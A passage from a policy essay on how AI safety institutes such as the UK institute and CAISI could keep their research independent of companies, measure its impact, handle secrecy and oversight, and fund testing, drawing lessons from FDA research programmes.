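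Companies can also influence what an institute studies, by deciding which models and information to share. Hatheway similarly argues that university researchers' dependence on companies for computing affects which questions they ask. An institute could adopt a version of C-Path's rule and require each project to answer a question that a named official or evaluator wants answered. But it should also set aside part of its budget for projects that no company or official has asked for, since nobody at the FDA had asked for the serum technique that later helped with H7N9 influenza.

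### How would an institute measure drift?

The FDA wrote research plans without saying how it would judge whether they had worked. An AI safety institute could do better by recording, a year after each project ends, whether the result changed a test, a company's safeguards or a government decision. The UK red team already hears from companies about the fixes they make, so it could start by counting those fixes. Someone outside the research team should check the count, because GAO had to rely mainly on what the FDA itself reported.

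The institute should also record how old its results are by the time people can use them. If it takes nine months to study a closed model, open-weight models may have the same hacking abilities before the study comes out. The study would still have some use, but it would be too late to help anyone decide whether to release the original model.

Outsiders will have trouble checking any of this if the results are secret. The UK institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and agencies, presumably in some cases because publishing it would help attackers. Parliament could examine the work in private, but Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting and then offered a date when members were unavailable.

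### Who pays?

Taxpayers fund both institutes, so their budgets depend on politicians rather than on AI companies. CAISI's $10 million limits its ability to run expensive tests, and the UK institute's budget is small compared with what companies spend on AI. A compulsory fee on AI companies would raise more, but the FDA's user fees paid mostly for reviews, and drug companies negotiated an end to the fees' early use for research. A fee for AI testing would therefore need to reserve a fixed share for research and let the institute choose the projects. As at the FDA, taxes would be a safer source of money for work that companies don't want done.

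Companies can also contribute credits instead of money. OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new British biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Credits help a laboratory that needs to run AI models, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value. But they can't be used for scientists' salaries, and an institute that relied on them for its own tests would still need the company's permission to test an unreleased model.
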